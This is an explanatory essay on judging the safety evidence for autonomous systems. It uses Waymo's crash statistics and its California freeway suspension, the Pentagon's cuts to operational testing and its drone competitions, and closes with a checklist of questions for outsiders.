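Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the fullest public record of any autonomous system in use. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Over that distance, its cars were in roughly 180 crashes that injured someone, 82 percent fewer than the about 1,020 the company estimates for human drivers. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had.

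To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. Finally, it raises the rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

That last correction favours Waymo but does not account for most of the difference. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 percent lower. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes in which an airbag deploys, and it has 82 percent fewer of those.

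The comparison cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage records are annual averages. It also includes all human drivers, not only careful ones. For decisions before release, Waymo compares its system's collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

The average also hides differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately. At the national rate in RAND's study, human driving would have led to only about three deaths over that distance.

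*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes an independent study that supports the main finding. The institute's researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in all such crashes was only 35 percent, and in Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though the Austin sample was small.

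The two studies cover some of the same miles but process the crash reports differently, so their close agreement on injuries is good evidence that the improvement is real. IIHS also warns that current data collection is inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

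### The freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

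The DMV's finding is compatible with the 82 percent reduction. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison there. The comparison also counts crashes, so a car that drives past road workers at speed without touching anyone does not worsen the company's record. Waymo says none of the closure incidents caused a collision or an injury.

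Near misses are evidence of danger. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision, but even if all 11 were independent trials, that would not rule out a collision in nearly one such incident in four. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but crash records don't show how often.

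#### Corrections that did not hold

Waymo had already tried to correct this fault by restricting freeway driving in May and recalling 3,871 vehicles in June. Quartz (2026) attributes the fault to software that sometimes failed to detect closure signs and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) dates the start of the software update to 16 June. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, and the autumn incidents followed. The update may have reduced the rate of incidents, but outsiders can't tell without the freeway mileage before and after it.

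Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from driving past school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo had already reported deploying the update when most of these violations took place.

Confirming a new correction on the road could take weeks or months. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If Waymo resumed the same amount of freeway driving, it would need roughly four weeks without an incident to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate had at least halved. Showing a tenfold reduction would take more than four months without an incident. Staged closures could supply evidence sooner, without putting road workers at risk.

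Waymo has reduced its envelope to surface streets for now, and it tests on freeways only with trained specialists behind the wheel. It responded to an earlier fault in the same way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that Waymo changed its operations on 20 April, the day one of its empty cars encountered a flooded road. An operator can shrink an envelope within hours but may need months to correct a fault reliably.

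Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways. The agency has given no timetable.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo's crash comparison combines many software versions, partly because each version alone has too few miles. The company says it uses tests against acceptance criteria and a safety case, rather than this comparison, to decide whether a release is safe enough. The long record gives some reason to trust this process on city streets, but it provides little evidence about freeways.

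### Speed against testing in defence

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He also ended its contractor support, citing an internal review that had found redundant functions. The armed services still run operational tests themselves, but the cut leaves fewer people outside the programmes to challenge a weak test plan or write an unfavourable report. Learned components probably need more of that scrutiny, because how much their tests reveal depends heavily on which conditions the planners omit.

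*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, examines eight bottlenecks that slow the military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as its case study. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, draws on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. He finds barriers in military culture, bureaucracy and industrial capacity as well as in the technology, and recommends that the Pentagon accept more industrial and operational risk.

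Steckler makes an exception for testing and oversight, which he wants the Pentagon to modernise instead of eliminating. He warns that gutting its capacity to test could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI at all. The second effect weakens the idea that less testing always means faster adoption, because a unit that distrusts its truck will not use it, however early it arrived.

#### The drone competitions

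The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program buys cheap one-way attack drones through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' products. In the second Gauntlet, held this year, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). All 11 models in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres, while only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10. The department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

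The rapid improvement is a good argument for repeated competitions with real users. But 1,858 sorties across 23 models averages only about 81 per model. Eighty-one flights without a failure would support a claim of about 96 percent reliability in the mix of conditions the model met. If every drone in the purchase were exactly that reliable, about 2,200 of the 60,000 would fail. The army might accept this for a cheap drone whose pilot chooses the target, but it should not accept software that chooses the wrong target at a similar rate. The announced sorties and distances also don't show how failures varied with jamming, weather or type of target.

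#### Learning from early use

Supporters of early fielding point out that testers can't think of everything that will happen in use, and that delay also harms people. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that deploying automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

The argument depends on how safe the first version is. Suppose crewed convoys on the supply road injure ten people a year, and two more years of testing would produce a much safer truck. If today's truck injures nine people a year, fielding it now means 18 injuries over those two years instead of 20, and the army would also learn from real journeys. But if the truck injures 12 people a year, fielding it now causes four extra injuries. The army cannot tell from the 300 live encounters which of these injury rates is right.

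Early use also gives an enemy a chance to find a weakness before the engineers do. Because every truck runs the same frozen model, a disguise that works against one truck works against them all. Waymo's closures show that finding a failure in use doesn't guarantee a lasting correction. But Steckler warns that it may be too late to adopt these systems once a major war has begun, because the forces would need to change their training, supply chains and doctrine too.

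The case for early use is strongest when a failure would do little harm, someone records every attempt, and commanders can quickly withdraw the system, as with a few autonomous trucks on a fenced road. The case is weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets near civilians, because its first failure may kill some of them.

### A checklist for outsiders

A journalist, legislator or buyer seldom sees the raw test data, but can still ask whether the testers characterised the system or merely demonstrated it:

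1. **What is the envelope?** It should give limits in measurable units and explain how the system detects each one.
2. **Which version did the testers use?** If the developers have retrained it since, ask which tests they repeated.
3. **How many independent trials were there, and how many failures?** The count should include abandoned attempts and every human intervention.
4. **How do the results vary by condition?** Ask for the worst condition as well as the average.
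5. **Who chose the tests?** Somebody outside the development team should have picked some of the conditions and withheld some of the data.
6. **How much of the evidence comes from simulation?** Ask for live results in the same conditions, including those where the simulator was wrong.
7. **What did a deliberate search for failures find?** A complex system with no known failures has probably not had a thorough search.
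8. **Did anyone play the enemy?** For a military system, that team should have had time to adapt after each run.
9. **What happens outside the envelope?** The testers should have triggered every fallback, including at awkward moments.
10. **What would reopen the decision?** Look for named changes, a person with the power to withdraw the system, and a way for users to report near misses.
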